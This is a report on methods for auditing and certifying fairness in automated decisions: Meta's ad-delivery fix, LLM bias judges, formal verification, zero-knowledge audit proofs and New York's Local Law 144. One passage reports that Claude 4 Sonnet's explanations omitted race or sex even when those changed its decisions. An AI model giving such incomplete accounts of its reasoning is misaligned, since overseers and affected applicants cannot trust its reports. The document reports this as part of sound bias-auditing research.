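Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested VRS in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* by buying ads as any customer could. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as golf, hair products and university courses, and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch VRS on. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget.

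VRS did what the settlement required. Without VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With VRS, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. These figures may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline and had to estimate it from the ads on which VRS was active.

But the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared, which is levelling down again. Dividing the $20 equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women reached more people in every group than VRS did, and cost less per person. The loss therefore came from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairness. These campaigns were small and short, however, and the effect on a large advertiser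 could be different.

The settlement's measure allowed this because it counts impressions, not people. An ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give every ad equal weight, so Meta could meet the 81% target while leaving out the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues present this as a loophole and have no evidence that Meta used it.

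Meta also extended VRS voluntarily to job and credit ads, where the settlement's targets don't apply, but the effect there was much weaker. Black users received 60–65% of the hair-product ad's impressions without VRS, 55–60% when the researchers declared it as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when they declared it as a housing ad. Meta probably applied a looser standard where no court required a strict one. In January 2023 the Justice Department said that court oversight of the housing system would last until June 27, 2026.

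### Can a language model judge bias?

VRS can count impressions, but many systems produce text, which a provider may want a second language model to check for bias. The second model can flag an openly stereotyped answer, but it can't determine from one rejection letter whether the system rejects women more often than men, because that requires comparing many letters.

Rare bias is hard to find even in single texts. Suppose 200 of 10,000 résumé summaries are biased, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 5% of the rest. It will flag 180 biased summaries and 490 acceptable ones, so nearly three in four flags will be false. If the false flags fall mostly on summaries about one group, they will also make a disparity appear where none exists.

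Recent tests suggest that such errors are common. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how far irrelevant features, such as the length of an answer, swayed models that compare answers. Most were seriously affected, including strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model dates from 2025, and most of these biases are not about social groups, but a judge that rates longer answers more highly could easily favour one group's applications over another's. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) tested social bias directly by asking models who would accept or reject a biased statement, and found that the models relied on implicit assumptions about social groups. It also cautions that no single task can certify a model as a reliable judge of bias.

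A careful set-up can reduce these risks. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to score other models' answers about international conflicts for bias towards particular countries. It deliberately excluded models from Claude's developer. A second judge model, from another developer, produced a consistent ranking. Hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly, and two people who scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judge's scores agreed with it reasonably well. These checks are encouraging, but 50 pairs is a small sample, and a judge that can detect bias between countries may not detect bias between job applicants.

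A model that checks its own work is harder to trust, because the same assumption may shape both the decision and the check. For instance, Claude 4 Sonnet never mentioned race or sex when explaining decisions that had changed with the applicant's race or sex. Language models seem more useful for inventing tests than for judging the results. In their automated search, Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to invent tests and a statistical test to judge the results.

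### Does built-in detection replace an outside audit?

A monitor has advantages over an outside auditor. It covers every decision about every real applicant, so a provider can't pass by treating a few test cases well. It also keeps running after the audit ends, when the provider might change the model or a new group of applicants might expose a fault. A monitor in Amsterdam's pilot could have flagged the bias against women once enough of them had been wrongly investigated.

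This assumes that the monitor's records are true and complete. A provider willing to give an auditor false answers could just as easily give a monitor false counts, and a reviewer who recalculates the totals would not notice. An honest provider's records can also be wrong, for example if its estimates of race are least accurate in the neighbourhoods where the bias is greatest.

A monitor also measures only what its designers chose, so the people who benefit from a lenient measure shouldn't be the only ones to choose it. VRS met every target in Guidehouse's 2023 and 2024 reports, but outsiders with $20 budgets showed that fewer people were seeing the ads. VRS can't detect bias in the advertiser's choice of audience either, because it uses that audience as the standard of fairness.

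A trustworthy monitor would still make an outside audit cheaper, because the auditor could spend less time estimating the gap and more time testing the monitor. An auditor of a hiring system could send in invented applications under men's and women's names and check that each appears in the log with the right group and the right decision. The auditor could then ask the provider to run the monitor on a copy of the model with a known bias, to see how many decisions the monitor needs before it raises the alarm.

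## Can fairness be proved mathematically?

Audits and monitors estimate a model's bias from the cases they cover. A mathematical proof can offer more certainty, but how much depends on what a company proves. It might prove a fact about the model's behaviour, for example that changing an applicant's sex would not change the decision for any applicant. Or it might prove that it correctly carried out an agreed audit on a model it keeps secret. The second kind of proof guarantees less about how the model treats people in general, because a correctly conducted audit can still miss bias.

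### Proving that sex never changes a decision

Formal verification means proving that a program has some property for every possible input. Most fairness verifiers check a narrow form of individual fairness. If f(x, s) is the decision about a person with protected attribute s and other features x, the property is

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x, s₁ and s₂.

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, illustrate the task with a toy hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score a from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and sex s, which is 0 for women and 1 for men. It has two hidden neurons:

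h₁ = max(0, 2a + 0.5s + 1.2e)

h₂ = max(0, −0.2a + 0.7s + 0.4e)

The output is 0.2h₁ − h₂, and the network selects anyone whose output is above zero. A step called ReLU takes the maximum of a neuron's sum and zero, so a neuron with a negative sum outputs zero.

A constraint solver can check the network by taking two copies of it, one for each sex, and searching for a score and experience at which their decisions differ. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses this approach. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the network has the property. Here it would find a counterexample, such as a score of 1 with three years' experience, where a woman's output is 0.12 and a man's is −0.48. But each neuron can be on or off, so a network with n neurons can require the solver to consider 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

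Kim and colleagues avoid most of this work by calculating bounds for whole ranges of applicants at once:

1. Take everyone with an interview score of 4 or 5. For women, h₁ is at least 8 and h₂ is at most 1.2, so the output is at least 0.2 × 8 − 1.2 = 0.4. The network selects them all.
2. For men, h₁ is at least 8.5 and h₂ is at most 1.9, which gives a lower bound of −0.2 and settles nothing. But that bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires no experience, with the highest h₂, which requires five years. Keeping track of how both neurons depend on experience raises the bound to 1.0, so the network selects all these men too.
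3. The same method shows that the network selects everyone with a score of 3.
4. For scores of 1 and 2, the bounds include zero, so the verifier divides the range further and looks for counterexamples.

The network makes the same decision for both sexes in 24 of the 30 combinations of score and experience. In the other six, it selects the woman and rejects the man. Anyone could check 30 combinations by hand, but one credit dataset that Kim and colleagues used allows more than 435 trillion.

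### How large a network can be verified?

Biswas and Rajan collected 25 small networks trained on bank marketing, credit and census data. An ordinary solver settled only one of them, even with 30 hours for each. Their tool, Fairify, divides the possible applicants into ranges and removes neurons that stay off throughout a range. It found counterexamples in 19 networks within 30 minutes each, and in three of the remaining six when given an hour for each.

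Kim and colleagues found counterexamples in all 25, and in seven further networks that they trained on COMPAS data. The tool took 101 seconds on the largest, which had 10,000 neurons. The number of input features can also be an obstacle. The COMPAS networks had only six, and the tool settled every possible input. On a census network with 13 features and 128 neurons, it took four minutes and left 81% of possible inputs undecided.

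More recent tools can handle more types of network, but not necessarily larger ones. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested their fairness verifier on two networks trained on census data, one with 24 hidden neurons and one with 50. It proved that changing the protected attribute would not change the decision for 89% of the people tested on the smaller network and 87% on the larger, in under a second per person. When the other features could also vary by up to 0.10, the shares fell to 22% and 27%, and the larger network took 99 seconds per person. The tool doesn't yet support attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words to each other.

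In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) turned census records into sentences, trained small language models to predict income from them, and tried to prove that swapping gendered words would not change the prediction. They succeeded for 90% of 50 sentences with a model of eight blocks (groups of layers), but for only 12% with a model of ten. The result doesn't show whether the larger model is less fair or the method is too imprecise to verify it. Chen and colleagues did not attempt BERT, a language model from 2018, because verifying it would take too much computation.

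The language models that screen résumés today are far larger than BERT. A bank that scores loan applications with a small network could use these verifiers, but an employer whose screening tool runs on a commercial language model could not.

### What the property leaves out

A model that never receives an applicant's sex satisfies the property, even if it marks applicants down for career breaks and so rejects more women. For data in tables, a developer can get this guarantee without a verifier by deleting the sex column. Verification is more useful when the attribute is hard to remove, as with gendered words in text, or when a regulator wants similar people to receive the same decision even if their other features differ slightly.

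The property also covers people who may never apply. In one of Biswas and Rajan's counterexamples, both people were 89 and worked 59 hours a week. A single counterexample therefore proves that the model can discriminate, but not that it often does. Kim and colleagues calculate the share of possible inputs that are provably fair by treating every combination of features as equally common, though they note that the method could use a more realistic distribution. A network could be provably fair for 98% of possible inputs and still be unfair to many real applicants if they are concentrated in the other 2%.

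Some researchers try to build fairness into a network instead of checking for it afterwards. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start with a provably fair network and update it only in ways that keep it provably fair. A fair starting point is easy to find, because a network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same answer. Keeping the network fair while it learns something useful is harder, but Zhang and Sun report that their trained networks were accurate.

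In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) instead repair a trained network. They choose some people whom it treats unfairly and adjust its weights until it provably gives each of them the same decision as everyone similar to them. On average, the repair improved fairness by 96% across the full datasets, compared with 71% for the best earlier method. But the proof covers only the chosen people and those similar to them, and the improvement across the full datasets is an experimental result.

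### Proofs about groups

Proving a claim about selection rates also requires knowing how common each type of applicant is. In the toy network, for example, if every applicant has an interview score of 3 or more, the network selects everyone, so there is no gap between women and men. If applicants are spread evenly across scores of 1 and 2 and all levels of experience, it selects 83% of women and 33% of men.

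*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes several ways to prove fairness mathematically. One samples repeatedly from a model of the population and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Another repeatedly divides the possible inputs into smaller ranges and calculates upper and lower bounds on the measure of group fairness. With either method, a mistake about the population can make the result wrong for the people who actually apply.

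The result can also become outdated if the population changes. A proof that covers every possible input still holds, whoever applies. For group measures, researchers have looked for guarantees that hold as long as the population doesn't change too much.

Total variation distance, a common measure of change, is the largest difference between two populations in the share of people who fit any one description. Suppose neither the male nor the female applicants change by more than ρ on this measure. "People the model selects" is one such description, so each group's selection rate can change by at most ρ. The gap between the two rates can therefore grow by at most 2ρ. If the gap is 0.04 today and ρ is 0.03, it will stay at or below 0.10.

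*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) develops bounds for group fairness that don't depend on why the population changed. Its example uses income and demographic data from US states to show how changes between 2014 and 2018 could make a model trained on the 2014 data both less fair and less accurate. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) instead gives an upper bound on how badly a model can perform on any population that is close enough to the training data and has equal base rates across groups. If no population meets both conditions, the method can't issue a certificate.

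Experiments offer some support for such guarantees. *FairDP* (2023) changed the mix of groups and outcomes between training and testing, and its fairness bound still held under some of these shifts.

The weak point is ρ, because nobody knows in advance how much the applicants will change. Amsterdam's welfare model became biased in the opposite direction during its pilot, possibly because the new applicants differed from past ones. Data can show that the limit ρ has been exceeded. For example, if the share of female applicants with a career break rises from 30% to 35%, the distance is at least 0.05. Showing that the limit still holds is much harder, since the share fitting some other description may have changed more. A regulator could still make the guarantee lapse as soon as any monitored feature changes by more than ρ.

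### Proving an audit of a secret model

The neural-network verifiers above need the model's weights, which a lender may refuse to reveal. Cryptography allows the lender to prove facts about the weights without disclosing them:

1. The lender puts the weights and a random number through a one-way function and publishes the short string that comes out. This string is called a commitment. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the lender can't later substitute different weights that match it.
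2. A regulator supplies 5,000 test applications.
3. The lender runs its model on them and computes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model has a parity gap of at most 0.05 on these applications.
4. The regulator checks the proof, and learns that the claim is true but nothing else about the weights.
5. When a customer later applies for a loan, the lender can prove in the same way that the decision came from the committed model.

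It is possible to prove something about numbers without revealing them, as a simple example shows. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that one ball is red and another is green. Ben hides them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Ben is soon convinced, but still doesn't know which ball is red. Proofs about neural networks use more complicated mathematics, but a false claim is similarly unlikely to pass.

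### OATH, FairProof and AudiFair

Three systems apply these methods to fairness. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a personal certificate. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) proves that the gap between groups is small, both on the lender's own data and on its customers' real applications. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) completes the certification before anyone uses the model.

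| System | What it proves | Reported cost | What customers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | This customer's decision would be the same with any protected attributes, even if other features changed slightly | 1.17 minutes per certificate on a credit dataset | Check their own certificate |
| OATH | The gap between groups is within a limit | 0.23 seconds during the application, then an average of 9.7 seconds per decision for a model with 42.5 million parameters | Send the auditor a commitment to their application and its result |
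| AudiFair | The model passes a fairness audit | 42 seconds to produce and 2 seconds to check, for 100 decision trees and 10,000 test cases | Nothing |

The number on a FairProof certificate is a cautious estimate of how far the customer's other features could move, whatever their sex or race, before the decision changed. A large number is reassuring, but a small one doesn't necessarily mean the model is biased. Someone who only just qualifies for a loan will get a small number even from a model that ignores sex and race completely, because a slight change in their other features could change the decision. FairProof is also slow. Franzese and colleagues put the customer's wait at about four minutes for a network with only 130 parameters.

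OATH is faster because the lender doesn't have to prove every decision while the customer waits. Each customer sends the auditor a commitment, which prevents the lender from altering the records later. The auditor then calculates the gap across all the applications, still without seeing them, and checks a random sample of decisions against the committed model. If the lender secretly used another model for 1% of its customers, a sample of 500 decisions would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one decision from that model, whether the lender had made a hundred thousand decisions or ten million. The average work per decision therefore falls as the lender makes more of them.

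The guarantee assumes that customers give true information and that none of the parties collude. In its standard form, OATH also sets a separate cut-off for each group to narrow the gap between them. US law forbids such cut-offs in employment tests.

AudiFair is the most convenient for customers because it requires neither their help nor their data. But a customer who wants to know whether a particular decision came from the certified model still needs a proof like the one in step 5 above. Franzese and colleagues estimated that a highly optimised system would take about nine minutes to prove one decision by ResNet-101, a large image-recognition network.

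All three systems must show that a computation ran correctly on particular cases. *FairZK* (2025) instead calculates a measure of fairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, so it doesn't need to run the model on test cases. It took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. Cryptographic proofs can therefore cover much larger networks than verifiers that check every possible applicant, though many language models are even larger.

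### Why the test data must be fresh

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine published schemes for certifying secret models and found six at least partly vulnerable, because the proof covered only a fixed test set. It proposes using test data that are independent of both the model and its training data. The lender should commit to its model before the regulator draws the test cases, as in steps 1 and 2 above. If the lender learns much about those cases during the audit, the regulator needs new ones for the next audit.

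The lender may worry that the regulator will pick cases to make the model look bad. AudiFair addresses this with coin tossing, which lets two parties who don't trust each other produce a random number. Suppose each secretly chooses a digit, publishes a commitment to it, and then reveals it. They add the digits and keep the last digit of the total, so 7 and 5 give 2. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random, because neither could see the other's digit first. Both sides can then trust a test set that depends on such numbers, but they still have to agree on the population it should represent.

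Results from independent test data are subject to the usual sampling error. If the 5,000 applications came from equal numbers of men and women, and the model selected about half of each, the margin of error for the gap would be about 0.03. Even with a flawless proof that the gap on the test set is 0.05, the gap among all applicants could be 0.08. Testing error rates on fresh data also takes longer, because the regulator has to wait to see who repays.

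### What to prove

A company that can choose what to prove will choose something its model satisfies. The same hiring decisions can satisfy predictive parity but fail the four-fifths rule, so an employer could prove that its model is fair by one measure while a critic proves that it is unfair by the other. Neither proof would show which measure matters more for hiring.

The choice of population and threshold can matter just as much. An employer could prove that the toy network has no gap among applicants with interview scores of 3 or more, and leave out those with lower scores, where the gap is 50 percentage points. A proof can show that a gap is below 0.05, but someone has to decide whether 0.05 is acceptable and which applicants to include. A regulator should settle the measure, population and threshold before the company commits to its model, and publish them so that people affected by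 the decisions can object.

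## What did New York's bias audit law produce?

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented test of compulsory bias audits. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits for commercial decision software when enforcement began in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion.

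### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains what an employer has to do:

- Before using a tool, it must make sure that an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year.
- It must publish the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. It must also publish how many people it could not place in a category.
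- It must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call this unrealistic because employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43.

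The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The audit also doesn't have to test whether the tool predicts who will do the job well, and a tool that picked applicants at random would have excellent impact ratios. Nor does the law require the audit to cover age or disability.

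Auditors can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct financial interest in either, but they don't need DCWP's approval. An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### What employers published

The city keeps no central collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports published by early November 2024, containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. Some of that software falls outside the law, so the share of companies that should have published an audit is unknown.

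In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' earlier study, in which 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit reports about 20 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, because the groups defined by both race and sex are often small. The 53% figure therefore doesn't mean that half the tools are biased, though each low ratio gives the employer a reason to investigate.

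Some auditors made the ratios look better by not following the law's definition, which divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under that definition. Suppose a tool selects 65% of Asian applicants, 50% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants should be 0.45/0.65 = 0.69, but it becomes 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 if the auditor uses white applicants as the comparison.

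### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants. DCWP doesn't let auditors infer the missing data. This avoids the errors of guessing race from names and addresses, but it means the published ratios leave these applicants out.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x more applicants are of unknown race. If all x belong to this group, its selection rate lies between

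s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

The lower figure applies if the tool rejected all of them, and the upper figure applies if it selected all of them. Dividing each figure by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants, and another 120 applicants didn't state their race. The published ratio would be 0.45/0.50 = 0.90. The table shows how much that ratio could change if the white selection rate stayed at 50%.

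| Assumption about the 120 people | Black applicants added | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are Black | 120 | (90/320)/0.5 = 0.56 | (210/320)/0.5 = 1.31 |
| Same racial mix as the known applicants | 20 | (90/220)/0.5 = 0.82 | (110/220)/0.5 = 1.00 |

In the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the first is unlikely to hold in practice. The second may be too generous, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do. The ratio also depends on what happened to the missing people in other groups. In the example, it would be 0.75 if the tool selected all 100 additional white applicants and rejected all 20 additional Black applicants.

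These figures show how little the published ratios rule out, but they are not evidence that 70% or 28% of the ratios really were too low. Employers could narrow the range without asking anyone's race by reporting how many of the unidentified applicants the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool selected 60 of the 120 unidentified applicants in the example, the lowest possible ratio would be 0.66 instead of 0.56.

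For the smallest groups, even a few unidentified people can make the ratio meaningless. Suppose the tool also selected three of five Pacific Islander applicants. If the 120 unidentified people were all Pacific Islanders, the group's ratio to white applicants could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.97, depending on how many of the 120 the tool selected. The law lets auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often omitted Pacific Islanders and Native Americans.

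### Pooled data and invented data

DCWP lets an employer publish an audit based on several employers' use of the same tool if that employer gave the auditor some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

Pooling employers' data can hide discrimination by one of them. Suppose ten employers use a tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine select 50 men and 50 women, but the tenth sets a higher cut-off for a different job and selects 50 men and 20 women. The pooled ratio of women to men selected is 470/500 = 0.94, and the tenth employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.40.

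Pooling employers' data can also produce a gap in selection rates that no single employer has. Suppose one employer selects 80% of its 900 male applicants and 80% of its 100 female applicants, and another selects 20% of its 100 male applicants and 20% of its 900 female applicants. Each selects men and women at the same rate, but together they select 740 of 1,000 men and 260 of 1,000 women, so the pooled selection rate for women is 0.35 times the rate for men.

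Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all about tools from the vendor HireVue, contained results that seemed to come from the same analyses. Pooling data from several employers may be an innocent explanation, but an applicant to JetBlue would learn little about JetBlue from such a report.

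If there isn't enough real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set standards for test data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will give every group a ratio close to 1 if the sample is large, whatever the tool would have done with real applications. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Invented applicants can be useful, as the paired tests of language models show, but only if the auditor runs them through the tool.

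### Employers that published nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about a tool. According to the researchers, nobody outside the companies can know whether the roughly 95% without a posted report were breaking the law.

Under DCWP's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers weigh the same tool's score against one other criterion, and one gives the score 51% of the weight while the other gives it 49%, only the first needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered and doesn't have to publish its reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer without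 an audit has no tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Employers also have reasons not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. An audit with a low ratio could help someone bring such a case. Publishing is less risky for employers with good results, so the published ratios are probably higher than those of hiring tools in general.

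The law relies partly on applicants to pressure employers by avoiding biased tools. But applicants have to find the audit first. Employers also don't have to offer a human review unless another law requires it, so an applicant who wants the job may have no practical alternative to the tool.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

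Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP had picked the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits. The potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how the employers published the results. Because every company had published an audit, the comparison doesn't cover employers that ignored the law completely.

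Complaints were unlikely to expose those employers either. Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools during the review period. When state auditors tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about the law never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, few applicants would know that a tool had scored them and that the law required an audit.

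DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is not very reassuring, because the agency waited for complaints and missed most of the potential problems in the audits it did read. A lack of money and expertise partly explains these failures. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner, had told the city council in June 2025 that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But the state auditors found that DCWP had largely failed to use its own investigative procedures or the help available from the city's technology office.

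Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits to employers, report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. DCWP promised to handle complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and check that employers renew them every year. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found. The Comptroller concluded that the law lets DCWP investigate without a complaint, although Wright and colleagues had thought it didn't.

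### What changed in 2026

The agency has become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A bill in the city council would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

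The rules for bias audits have not changed. In July 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still showed the rule that took effect in July 2023. In August, the agency's main page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still linked to the 2023 guidance and listed no enforcement action, though it had a link for online complaints and a list of violations people could report. More staff could catch employers that don't publish an audit, but the audits can still use random scores or another employer's applicants.

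### Did auditing fail, or did the law ask for too little?

Most of the failures had nothing to do with opacity, so this record is only weak evidence that audits can't deal with opaque systems. If every tool had been a simple points system that anyone could read, applicants would still have left their race blank, employers would still have pooled their data, and DCWP would still have overlooked the problems. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from past decisions without understanding how the tool made them.

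Secrecy caused some difficulties. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and auditors told researchers they struggled to get the data they needed. Reports often lacked a version number, so Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios between 2023 and 2024 reflected a change in the tool. A law could solve both problems by placing duties on vendors as well as employers, although Wright and colleagues note that the city has no regulatory power over vendors based elsewhere.

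The better explanation is that the law required too little and the city didn't enforce what it did require. For instance, the law requires employers to publish the date they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find it in 86% of the audits. DCWP's rule also narrowed the law. The research institute Data & Society supported the law's aim but warned in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the draft rule defined the covered tools too narrowly.

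Adding a pass mark would not be enough, and could make some problems worse. If employers needed a ratio of at least 0.8 to use a tool, they would have a stronger incentive to pool their data with others or to collect less information about race. A regulator would first have to specify how an audit must treat people with missing data and whose applicants it must cover. A pass mark would also not measure how well the tool chooses employees. Amendments to New York's anti-discrimination law address that question. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that an employer whose AI tool has a discriminatory effect could be liable unless it can show that the tool is job-related and serves a business necessity, and that no less discriminatory practice would meet that need.

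### The case for a first step

Supporters can fairly say that the law produced information where there had been almost none. Before 2023 few employers published selection rates by race and sex for their hiring software. Gerchick and colleagues have compiled 116 audits into a public dataset, and more than half disclosed at least one ratio that an employer might have preferred to keep private. The law also created a market for auditors. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country, and as an example of how cities and states are making their own rules in the absence of comprehensive national legislation. Other legislatures can learn from the law's mistakes.

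The main argument against this view is that a weak audit may be worse than none if people believe it. News outlets reported in 2023 that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law never required. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that no bias influenced its screening features, but the public version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. An applicant who trusted such a verdict might not complain about a biased tool.

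Several remedies would cost little. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator publish all the audits in one place and keep the old ones. The city could go further and require every employer that uses hiring software to either register an audit or state why it doesn't need one. DCWP could then check those statements, and failing to file either one would itself be a violation.

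## What would a fairness certificate have to state?

New York's law requires an audit but sets no standard for the tool to meet. A certificate needs such a standard, and it also has to specify the version of the tool, the applicants and the measure of bias. Without those details, nobody could show that a claim such as "this hiring tool is free of bias" is false.

### The contents

Suppose a retailer uses a language model to rank résumés and interviews the top half of its applicants. A useful certificate might contain these entries:

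| What the certificate states | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Ranking model 4.2, with the prompt and settings on file |
| Use | Choosing the top half of applicants for sales jobs at one retailer |
| Groups | Women and men; no other groups certified |
| Metric and reason | Gap in selection rates, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed |
| Tolerance | 0.05 in either direction, set before the test |
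| Population and data | 6,880 real applicants from January to June 2026, none of them used in training; sex as stated by applicants |
| Access | Queries and the log of past decisions; no access to weights |
| Result | Gap of 0.021, with a 90% interval from 0.001 to 0.041; first attempt |
| Validity | One year, or until the model, prompt, cut-off or type of job changes |
| Withdrawal | If monitoring shows a gap above 0.05, or if the retailer gave false data |
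| Auditor | Name, who chose the auditor and who paid |

A fairness certificate would have to state which fairness metric the audit used and why. A model can rarely pass every fairness test, so a company that didn't have to justify the metric could pick whichever one suited it. The test data must also be new to the company, or the company could tune the model to that data.

The choice of tolerance can decide whether a system passes. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, compared quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers for mostly minority postcodes and for white postcodes of similar risk. To pass, an insurer had to keep the ratio of the two prices between 0.80 and 1.25, and the difference below 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. All 34 failed. But one insurer, Garrison, charged only 9% more in minority postcodes, a difference of $34 a year, and would have passed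 if the ratio had been the only test. The quotes were for a single type of driver and the comparison accounted for only two risk factors, so Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of their method.

The certificate should also identify the statistical method, at least in an accompanying report. Huang and Hooker tested whether each insurer's pricing used an area's risk level as a proxy for race. With the usual formula for the margin of error, they found no significant cases. That formula wrongly treats two estimates from the same prices as independent. After correcting this, they found a significant effect for all 34 insurers, and the effect was large enough to flag for 16 of them.

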